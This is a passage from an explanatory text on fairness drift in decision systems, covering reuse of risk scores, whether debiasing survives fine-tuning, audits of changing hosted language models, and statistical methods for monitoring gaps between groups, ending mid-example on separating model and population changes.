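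Chicago police changed how they used a risk score more than they changed the score itself. In 2013 they piloted the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of becoming homicide victims, and planned to visit those near the top with warnings and offers of social services. Later versions estimated the chance of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender, and having been shot before raised a person's score. Putting victims and offenders on one list makes sense for offering help, since both are in danger. But if detectives use the same list to look for suspects, a man who has been shot twice will rank near the top because he was a victim.

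RAND researchers evaluated the pilot, which covered 426 people. They found no sign that being on the list changed anyone's risk of being shot, but people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting than similar people who weren't. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects. Some of the difference could also reflect real risk that the comparison missed. The police stopped using the list in 2019.

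The same thing can happen at the benefits agency from the earlier examples. Suppose it offers help with forms to the families in the 1,000 files with the highest expected recovery, instead of investigating them. The list still covers 7.5% of group A and 20% of group B, but this gap now benefits group B, whereas it was a burden when the agency investigated everyone on the list. The 540 families with no overpayment lose little from an offer they don't need. The agency should worry more about the families it leaves out, because the list misses 55% of the overpayments in group A and 60% of those in group B. The list also still puts the largest sums first, and the families who owe most aren't necessarily those who would benefit most from help with a form.

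Old cut-points can also be wrong for the new action. If a home visit costs €150 and recovers €1,000 when a family has been overpaid, it is worth making when the chance of overpayment is above 15%. If a phone call costs €20 and prevents an average of €250 in overpayments among families who would otherwise be overpaid, it is worth making above 8%. A team that keeps the 15% cut-point will not call families between 8% and 15%, even though those calls would save more than they cost on average.

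### Does debiasing survive further training?

*Pretraining* a language model means training it on a huge body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. If someone has already *debiased* the model, by training or editing it to reduce its stereotypes, whoever fine-tunes it next might hope that the new model inherits the improvement.

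Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning mostly doesn't reduce bias in the finished classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies. Before fine-tuning, they weakened the model's links between occupations and pronouns by varying amounts. The finished classifier had roughly the same gaps between "he" and "she" biographies every time. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

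Skipping pretraining also left the pattern of gaps much the same, so most of the pattern seemed to come from the fine-tuning data. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's true-positive rate for "she" biographies rose by 6.5% relative to the rate for "he" biographies. When the original model's bias was lower by as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses, this relative rate changed by only 0.5%. Even so, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies didn't remove the gaps, probably because the wording of the biographies differed as well.

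Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on words that name a group, such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it again on other posts, without the penalty. The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows the total gap, summed over many groups, between the false alarm rate on sentences naming each group and the overall rate. A lower total is fairer.

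| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage only, no debiasing | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both stages, no debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both stages, debiasing in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Last stage only, with debiasing | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The second and third rows differ only in the debiasing. Debiasing clearly helped when both sets of posts came from Gab. When the source changed, it helped by less than two points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Most of the improvement over the first row came from the extra round of hate speech training. In a further test, Jin and colleagues moved a model from predicting occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to. The debiased model had a smaller gender gap than one reused without debiasing (9.3 points against 10.5), but RoBERTa fine-tuned on the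 new task alone had a smaller gap than either, at 8.0.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues edited a general-purpose model, while Jin and colleagues debiased a model that already did a task close to the final one. Steed and colleagues say their results tend to support Jin's method, because both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier. But a later round of fine-tuning could overwrite the debiasing too. Debiasing in the last stage gave the lowest figure in every column of the table, so whoever does the final training is probably in the best position to reduce a gap.

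### What newer language models add

Many organisations now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two people with different occupations. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male, with and without a task prompt. Across 40 occupations, the results with a prompt were strongly correlated with those without one, at 0.94 or above.

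The size of the bias changed more than its pattern. Adding instructions reduced the average difference from 37 to 28 percentage points in the smaller Llama 3 model and from 22 to 10 in the larger one. The correlation was also much weaker for some other traits, at 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. Prompt instructions may therefore reduce a bias, but relying on them to remove it seems unwise.

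Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a fair model less fair. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on ordinary conversations, using methods that add or adjust only a small number of parameters. They tested 235 variants on questions such as who is bad at maths, asked after a passage that mentions a boy and a girl but doesn't say which of them is, so the right answer is "unknown". A quarter of the variants scored at least 13 percentage points lower on such questions after fine-tuning.

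The categories that began fairest tended to worsen the most, although they also had the most room to worsen. Learning a short string of artificial input to place before each question did more damage than making small adjustments inside the model. Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 models on programming exercises, and accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell in those models too. So an operator can't assume that a model will stay fair just because its new training data have nothing to do with people. A safety test would have been a poor substitute for a fairness test, since the average change in safety across the 235 variants was small and not statistically significant.

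Training a model to be fairer in one respect can make it less fair in another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three models to treat gender more fairly raised their average accuracy on a bias test by about 3%. But on questions that the text didn't settle, all three got significantly worse at avoiding stereotypes about physical appearance.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which used language models to make predictions from tables of data, also gives some support to the earlier point about the last stage. In 72.2% of comparisons, fine-tuning was significantly fairer than putting a few examples in the prompt. Correcting the data before fine-tuning helped further.

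To check whether debiasing still has an effect after fine-tuning, an operator can fine-tune the original model and the debiased one on the same data, then compare their fairness gaps. Testing only the debiased model would not show whether its fairness came from the debiasing or from the new data.

### The pull of pretraining

Ordinary overwriting might explain these losses. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose something stronger, that a model tends to return towards its pretraining behaviour when someone trains it further. They call this *elasticity*. Their explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than any later correction. Under their assumptions, a small amount of new training has roughly this effect:

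loss of fit to the small dataset ≈ (size of large dataset ÷ size of small dataset) × loss of fit to the large dataset

If a developer pretrains a model on a million documents and debiases it with a thousand, further training would harm the model's fit to the debiasing data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The formula behind this estimate holds only up to a constant factor, so it gives only a rough scale.

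In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.167 going from the third copy back to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also just mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

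In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the model approaching its pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

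It's hard to say how far this applies to fairness. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured a fairness gap. The second experiment trained models in the opposite direction, whereas most organisations fine-tune for an unrelated task. The losses that Taraghi and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning are consistent with elasticity, but they didn't test whether their variants had moved back towards pretraining. Steed and colleagues found similar gaps in versions of the occupation classifier that had no pretraining to return to, which is some evidence against elasticity.

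If elasticity holds for fairness, a model is most likely to keep the priorities it learned from its pretraining text, even though nobody chose them as priorities. The effects of a later debiasing step would be among the first to disappear.

### A model that the provider can change

An organisation that rents a model requests it by name, such as "gpt-4.1", and the provider controls which model responds and how it is set up. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways this can undermine an old fairness test. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model.

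Facchini asked models from five providers to decide whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founder differed only in name, pronouns and university. Each full test used 216 founder profiles, repeated 25 times. Facchini ran the tests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, totaling 248,400 requests.

Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in all 16 runs. When Facchini tried six pitches on six models, this premium was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The premium may have an economic justification, so it isn't necessarily unfair, but it is useful for checking whether an old result still holds.

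Only gpt-4.1 was still available under its old name after a year. Its elite premium had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. The pattern of nine effects had changed by more than chance would explain, though the change in any single effect did not pass the strictest test. The prompts were identical, so the change came from OpenAI's side, but Facchini can't tell from the answers whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it without saying so.

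The successor models kept the premium but changed its size. The standardised gap in the table is the gap in euros divided by the spread of all the amounts the model gave.

| Older and newer model | Gap in euros, older | Gap in euros, newer | Standardised gap, older | Standardised gap, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-3.7-flash | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
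| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| mistral-large-2411, mistral-large-2512 | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Mistral's premium fell slightly in euros but more than doubled on the standardised scale, because the new model's amounts varied much less. The same model could therefore be reported as fairer or less fair, depending on which measure was used. DeepSeek's premium shifted from the amount of funding towards the chance of getting any. Among founders who got funding, the gap shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, which an auditor who looked only at that group would have reported as an improvement. But the gap in the chance of getting any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

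For three of the pairs, the older and newer models were tested a year apart, so the passage of time may account for some of the difference. Facchini ran each 2026 model at most twice on the same pitch, which makes it hard to separate real change from noise. Claude's standardised gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. Facchini also developed the main theory after seeing the first two rounds of data.

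Repeated tests of this kind are valuable because most comparisons over time have measured something else. Facchini cites one study that found large changes in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions between March and June 2023. Another found that GPT-3.5's biases in management decisions stayed largely the same between an early and a late version. Neither study tested hiring or lending, and their differing results suggest that an operator has to repeat the test for its own task.

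Providers' notice periods give limited protection. OpenAI and Mistral each state a notice period of six months for their main models, but gave three months' notice for the two models that Facchini could check. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the switch in its changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

A customer that rents a model usually can't keep a frozen copy of it, but it can save a fixed set of test cases with the exact prompts and the answers from launch day, and rerun them whenever the provider announces a change. It should also rerun them on a schedule, since changes can come unannounced. Running the test two or three times at launch would show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

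### Questions to settle before reuse

Suppose a lender wants to buy the benefits agency's overpayment score. It should settle four questions first:

- *What did the score predict?* It predicted overpayments, many of which are honest mistakes on a complicated form. The lender needs to know who will repay a loan, so it should test the score on its own past loans before using it.
- *For whom?* The agency fitted the score to people who claim benefits. Even if the score is well calibrated for them, it may mean little for a loan applicant who has never filled in a claim.
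- *With what action attached?* A high score led to a check, in which a caseworker looked at the file and could find nothing wrong. If the lender refuses loans above the same cut-point, nobody looks, and an error that once cost a family an afternoon now costs them the loan.
- *Who can change it?* The agency refits its model every January for its own reasons. A score of 0.6 could mean something different in February, so the lender needs advance notice of each refit and a period in which it can run the old and new scores side by side.

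## Measuring whether priorities have moved

An operator that runs an old and a new score side by side will nearly always find some differences. It then has to work out whether they are larger than chance would produce, and whether they are large enough to matter. A sound comparison has five steps:

1. *Choose the measures from the launch record*, so that nobody can pick whichever ones look good later.
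2. *Fix the decision margin.* This is the size of change, set in advance, below which the operator treats a difference as no change.
3. *Draw fresh labelled cases*, meaning cases with known outcomes that nobody used to train the model or to decide on an update.
4. *Run the frozen model and the current one on these same cases.*
5. *Report each group's rates as well as the gap between them.*

### Choosing the measures and the margin

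The right fairness measure depends on what each kind of error does to people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, derive the measure from the decision a score is used to make. Suppose a hospital uses a score to decide which patients get nursing visits after discharge. A missed patient loses the help, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, so the share of missed cases matters most. At a benefits agency, a false alarm means a needless check, so the share of correct files that staff check matters as well.

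Because of fairness drift, the list should also include the trade-off itself, such as the €60 per check that the benefits agency gave up to spare group B. If the marginal amount given up is €60 under both the frozen and current models on the same files, that trade-off hasn't changed, even if a gap between groups has.

The list of measures should be short. If an operator tests 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has.

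The margin is easier to set in numbers of people than in percentage points. In the agency's group B, 250 files hold an overpayment and 1,750 don't. A one-point change in the share of overpayments found is two or three files, but a one-point change in the share of correct files checked is 17 or 18 families. Using the same margin for both would mean ignoring many more unnecessary checks than missed overpayments.

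The operator then calculates a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true change in 95% of such comparisons. If the whole interval lies above the positive margin, the gap has grown, and if it lies below the negative margin, the gap has shrunk. If it fits between the two margins, the gap has not changed meaningfully. Any other result is inconclusive.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a larger agency checks random files until it has found 800 overpayments in group A and 200 in group B. It then runs both models on these files.

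| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models find it | 528 | 130 |
| Only the frozen model finds it | 32 | 14 |
| Only the current model finds it | 48 | 6 |
| Neither finds it | 192 | 50 |
| Share found by the frozen model | 70% | 72% |
| Share found by the current model | 72% | 68% |

Group B used to be 2 points ahead of group A and is now 4 points behind, a change of 6 points. Comparing only the sizes of the two gaps would give a change of 2 points. The 95% interval for the 6-point change runs from about 1.1 to 10.9 points. With a margin of 1 point, the agency would conclude that the gap had moved towards group A, but with a margin of 5 points the result would be inconclusive, so someone who set the margin after seeing the result could choose either conclusion.

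### How many cases it takes

Without a frozen model, the agency would have to compare this year's gap with the gap it measured in an earlier year, on different people. The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then much larger. If the true-positive rate is p in both groups and years, and each year's sample has the same number of true cases, it is:

standard error of the change = √(2 × p × (1 − p) × (1/true cases in A + 1/true cases in B))

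Suppose an agency's system catches 70% of true cases in each of two groups, which have 800 and 200 true cases per year. The standard error of the year-to-year change in the gap between the groups' rates is then about 5.1 percentage points. A real change of 5 points would be no bigger than this usual noise, and the agency would detect it only about 16% of the time when testing at the 5% significance level.

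Detecting a 5-point change 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, requires a standard error of about 1.8 points (5 ÷ 2.8). That takes about 6,600 true cases from group A and 1,650 from group B in each period. The small agency from the earlier examples couldn't reach those numbers even if it checked every file, because it has only 800 and 250 overpayments in the two groups. Even France's family benefits agency, with 6,000 random checks a year, would find only about 300 large, long overpayments among single parents and 800 among other households.

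The agency needs fewer cases if it tests both models on the same ones, because the cases on which the models agree cancel out. In the table above, the models disagree on 10% of true cases in each group, and the standard error is about 2.5 points. At that rate of disagreement, the agency needs about 1,570 true cases from group A and 390 from group B, and it needs them only once. If the models disagree twice as often, it needs twice as many cases.

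The frozen-model comparison helps in finding the cause of a change because it includes only what the two models do differently, whereas a comparison between years also includes any change in the claimants.

### Small samples exaggerate gaps

Ceross and Zhu, in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine how often comparisons with a frozen model lead to the right conclusion. They measure the change in a gap over several periods like this:

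D = (100 ÷ T) × Σ (|current model's gap| − |frozen model's gap|)

T is the number of periods, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, whichever group is ahead. A positive D means the current model has the larger gap on average.

Recording the size of a gap between two groups without its direction creates a bias. Suppose a model finds the same share of true cases in both groups. In any one sample, one group will come out slightly ahead by luck. Over many samples these chance gaps average out to zero, but only if the auditor records which group was ahead. The average of their sizes alone stays above zero, so the model seems to have a gap that doesn't exist.

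The bias is largest when the true gap is small, so it can affect the two models differently. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, while the current one has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The true change is therefore an increase of 5 points. These are the average estimates, in points:

| True cases per period, smaller and larger group | Frozen model's gap (truly 0) | Current model's gap (truly 5) | Change (truly 5) |
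|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | 3.05 |

Even with 2,500 true cases per period, the comparison understates the increase by nearly two-fifths. Averaging over ten such periods cuts the random variation by about two-thirds but leaves the average estimate at 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong figure. If a model is fair at launch, any gap that opens later will tend to look smaller than it is.

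Using the same cases for both models can also make the estimate less precise when it measures only the size of the gap. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, the overlap between the two models' decisions cut the estimate's variance by about half when both models favoured the same group, but raised it by half when they favoured opposite groups. An operator can avoid both problems by also reporting the change with its direction, as in the 6-point movement above.

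### More answers and more wrong answers

Auditors often calculate an interval with a *bootstrap*. They redraw cases at random from their sample thousands of times and recalculate the change each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of these results as the interval. The basic method flips that interval around the original estimate. If the estimated change is 2 points and the percentile interval runs from 0.2 to 3.0, the basic interval runs from 1.0 to 3.8. With a margin of 0.5, the percentile result is inconclusive, while the basic one shows an increase.

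Ceross and Zhu compared these methods in 2,000 simulated audits, where they knew the true change. The audits covered 20 histories of a model that its operator updated at fixed intervals, with ten periods and 1,250 cases in each. The margin was 0.5 points.

| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Share of conclusions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
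| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, with smaller redraws | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but 14 times as many wrong ones. The data and interval widths were the same. Of the 43 errors, 13 were false conclusions that updating had reduced the gap. This is probably the most dangerous kind of mistake, since it gives the operator a reason to stop checking.

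These results don't show that the percentile method is always safer. When the true increase was 5 points and there were 2,500 true cases per period, the method's intervals contained that increase in only 12% of audits, although 58% of audits led to the correct conclusion that the gap had grown. In three of the simulated settings, the intervals from a far more cautious method always contained the true change but never supported a conclusion. The simulations used only one simple type of model.

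An operator should therefore test its chosen method on simulated data that resemble its own, and count the errors both among all audits and among the conclusive ones. It should also expect many inconclusive results, which aren't evidence that nothing has changed. With 1,250 cases per period, the percentile method was inconclusive 96% of the time.

### Why the gap is not enough

As the surgical study showed, a gap can close just because one group's results get worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a consumer loan model that predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After Narla adjusted the cut-points to equalise the groups, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model had gone from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% in every income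 group, twice the true default rate. Some of this increase came from a new rule for choosing cut-points, which Narla introduced at the same time as the fairness constraint.

Very small groups can distort the gap too. Narla's test data on criminal defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's largest gap in error rates between racial groups was 100 points, the maximum possible. The gap fell to about 30 points when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people. A minimum group size avoids such results but leaves the smallest groups unchecked, so an operator may need to pool several years of cases from those groups.

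How records are weighted can also change the result. Ceross and Zhu applied frozen and regularly updated models to US census records on employment. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when records were weighted by the number of people each represented. Either way, the false-positive rate for Black people was higher with updating, by 0.6 or 1.1 points, so reporting only the narrower gap would have hidden a worse result for them.

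Ceross and Zhu recommend that an audit report describe the population and periods compared, how the auditor obtained cases and outcomes, the method for calculating the interval, the margin and the reason for it, and each group's rates under both models.

### Control charts

A yearly audit can miss a problem for months. Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process starts to go wrong, and the same charts can track a fairness gap. A common type is the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses:

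new total = old total + this month's gap − usual gap − allowance (or zero, if that is higher)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) uses a chart like this to track how well a model reads mammograms, with an alarm when the total exceeds four standard deviations of the measure. A second total, calculated the same way in the opposite direction, detects decreases.

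Suppose an agency's gap is usually 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. It sets an allowance of 1 point and an alarm at 8.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The chart raises an alarm in month 6. No month was more than two standard deviations above normal, so a rule that flagged only individual months at least three standard deviations above normal would have missed the change. *Towards Fair ML* (Kruyt, 2023), a master's thesis, tested several monitoring methods on 13 artificial datasets and found that CUSUM charts were among the three most effective.

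A lower alarm limit catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM chart on artificial patient data for 16 medical conditions. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients the chart followed than on which condition the model predicted. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another.

To use the chart, the operator must also know the usual gap. Narla instead measured gaps against a fixed standard of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that nine of 21 adjusted models failed it almost from the start. A fixed standard is good for finding unacceptable gaps but poor for finding drift, because a gap that rises from 0.02 to 0.09 would never raise an alarm, though it has more than quadrupled since launch.

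An alarm shows that something has changed, but that may only be the mix of people the system handles. *Risk-adjusted* charts account for this by adding up the differences between actual results and those expected for the particular cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes them for monitoring medical AI, and recommends that an alarm prompt a review of the whole system, including the mix of patients. An operator with a frozen model can instead chart the difference between that model's gap and the current model's gap on each month's cases, which removes much of the effect of a changing population.

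### Tests that allow repeated looks

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single look at the data. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the monthly results are independent. Testing only once, at the end of the year, keeps the chance at 5% but leaves people exposed to a fault for longer.

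Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. They imagine a sceptic who starts with €1 and bets that the model is unfair. Cases arrive in pairs, one from each group, and after each pair:

new money = old money × (1 + stake × (decision for A − decision for B))

For true-positive rates, each pair contains one true case from each group, and a decision counts as 1 if the model detects the case and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 0.25, the sceptic's money grows by a quarter when the model detects only group A's case, shrinks by a quarter when it detects only group B's, and otherwise stays the same. The sceptic must set each stake before seeing the pair, but can use earlier pairs to choose it and can bet on either group.

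If the model treats the groups equally, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare the model unfair once the money reaches €20, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5% over the whole audit. The number of pairs needed depends mostly on the size of the gap, and roughly quadruples when the gap is halved.

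Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction caused far more false alarms than it should have. Correcting for the repeats reduced the false alarms but made the ordinary test slower than the betting test to detect unfair models. The betting test also worked when they swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 steps, although it is not guaranteed to catch a gap that opens and later closes.

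Their basic test checks for any gap at all, so it rarely suits a system that had one at launch. A second version checks only for gaps larger than a chosen tolerance, which could be the launch gap plus the decision margin. The same approach should also work on the difference between the frozen and current models' decisions, with the sceptic betting that there has been a change since launch.

The operator may keep editing the model during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study which edits leave a fairness measure unchanged and how few labelled cases an auditor needs to estimate that measure while the edits continue. Their detailed limits cover equal selection rates, so they don't show how to audit the cases a model misses.

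### Runtime monitors

Decisions can also change the people they affect. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) built monitors that estimate the current gap between two groups after every decision. The monitors use each person's group, a relevant feature such as a credit score, the decision, and what the person did next, and they don't need access to the model.

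The monitor also needs a *change function*, a rule for how each event affects the group's average. In the lending example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by one point and defaulting lowers it by one. In a group of 1,000 people, each event therefore moves the average by 0.001. The monitor subtracts all the changes so far from each observed score, which gives an estimate of the group's average on the first day. It averages these estimates and adds the changes back to get today's average.

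In simulations, the estimates stayed close to the true gap, and each took about three millionths of a second to compute. A simulated lender that only maximised its own reward ended up with a smaller gap in credit scores between the two groups than one that gave qualified applicants in both groups an equal chance of a loan.

The change function is a large assumption, because real credit scores don't move by one known step and also change for reasons that a lender never sees. A benefits agency would have no reliable rule for how one check affects a group's future overpayments. The guarantee is also weaker than the betting test's because it applies to each moment separately, so an auditor who waits for the first interval that excludes zero will get false alarms more often than the stated rate. Because the monitor measures effects on people, it may pick up fairness drift instead of a change in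 the lender's priorities.

### When outcomes or groups are unknown

All these methods are less reliable when outcomes are missing. The benefits agency can use its own checks to track how many were needless, but not what share of overpayments it missed. The comparison with the frozen model also becomes uneven, because the current model chose the files and nobody opened those that only the frozen model would have picked.

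The agency can do much of the comparison between the current model and the frozen one without a huge random sample if it also checks some of the files that only one model picks. Suppose each model picks 200 files that the other doesn't, and 60 of the current model's 200 contain an overpayment, compared with 80 of the frozen model's. The current model then finds 20 fewer, whatever is in the files that both picked. The agency still needs random checks to estimate the total number of overpayments, which it needs to calculate each model's true-positive rate.

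The betting test can use an uneven sample if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection and gives more weight to underrepresented types of case. But weighting cannot correct for a type of file that staff never open. A runtime monitor has a similar problem when people's reactions go unrecorded, because it then misses changes that it needs to include in its total.

Late outcomes can delay or distort the measurement. The federal prison tool predicts outcomes over three years, so nobody can calculate its full error rate for this year's releases until that time has passed. If disputed benefit cases take longest to settle, the latest months on a chart of settled cases will include too few of them. The operator should allow every month the same time for cases to settle, for example by counting only those settled within six months.

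While outcomes are unavailable, an operator can still compare scores. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) compares groups' scores across their full range, which can reveal differences that don't appear at a single cut-point. In the paper's illustration, both groups have about a 95% chance of a favourable decision at one cut-point, but at another the chances are 60% and 90%. Scores alone can't show whether the model has become less accurate for one group or that group's circumstances have changed.

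Even this requires knowing who belongs to which group. When an operator has to guess, its mistakes make the gap look smaller:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" who are really B − share of "B" who are really A)

Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the decisions make the gap between groups look smaller. If 20% of each labelled group belongs to the other, a true gap of 10 points looks like 6. If the operator later improves its guesses so that only 10% are wrong, the same gap looks like 8, and a chart could raise an alarm when only the labels have changed. Whoever keeps the chart should recalculate the earlier months with the new labels before comparing them.

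### Uber drivers' pay, measured from outside

People outside a company usually can't run its model, but they may be able to collect its decisions. In the UK, people have a legal right to request the data that a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used data that 258 Uber drivers obtained this way, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers chose what to measure together with the drivers and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange.

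Uber used to set fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, so they couldn't work out Uber's cut.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
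| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average (mean) cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the years before and after the change, and account for inflation but not for drivers' own costs. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work, as an employment tribunal decided it does, but by only 3% under Uber's definition. The conclusion depends largely on the measure, which is a good reason to choose the measure before seeing the results.

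Uber said its cut had stayed stable, and on average it had, but the cut now varied widely and tended to be higher on expensive trips. This pattern can increase the amount Uber keeps without changing its mean cut. For example, if one trip costs £10 and another costs £30, Uber keeps £10 in total by taking 25% of each. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, its mean cut is still 25%, but it keeps £13.

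The last row of the table probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. Its "before" period runs from January 2020 to February 2022 because the fare records for the following year were unusable. Uber's cut was still 20% in the first year of that period. Binns and colleagues also don't say the figures are adjusted for inflation, and UK prices rose sharply between the two periods.

The most direct evidence on individual drivers comes from the 114 with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21.

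Binns and colleagues also tried something close to a frozen-model comparison. They trained models to predict pay from earlier trips and tested them on later ones, with a score of 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, and the researchers conclude that drivers' old knowledge of what a trip would pay was no longer useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips and 0.83 on 2024 trips. If the old patterns had vanished, that model should have scored badly too. The −54 may instead mean that Uber had changed how it recorded something.

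The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with complaints may have been more likely to join. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over these years, so the study can't show how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing. It does show that drivers' records can reveal changes that don't appear in a company's averages. Uber has since started showing drivers its average weekly cut, but it first subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees, so drivers can't compare that figure directly with the study's 29%.

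## Finding the cause of a measured change

Most measured changes in a decision system have several possible causes, as the fall in Uber drivers' pay did. The system may be handling different people, the operator may have changed the model, someone may have changed a rule or cutoff, or staff may be using the system differently. If only the people it handles have changed, a wider gap between groups is fairness drift, not a change in priorities.

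### Two models and two populations

An operator can separate the effect of a change in the model from that of a change in the population by running the old and new models on both last year's and this year's cases. Suppose 10% of a benefits agency's group A claimants are self-employed. In group B, the share rose from 20% last year to 40% this year. The old model flagged 30% of self-employed claimants, and the new one flags 50%. Both flag 10% of everyone else.

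| | Last year's claimants flagged, A / B | Gap | This year's claimants flagged, A / B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% / 14% | 2 points | 12% / 18% | 6 points |
| New model | 14% / 18% | 4 points | 14% / 26% | 12 points |

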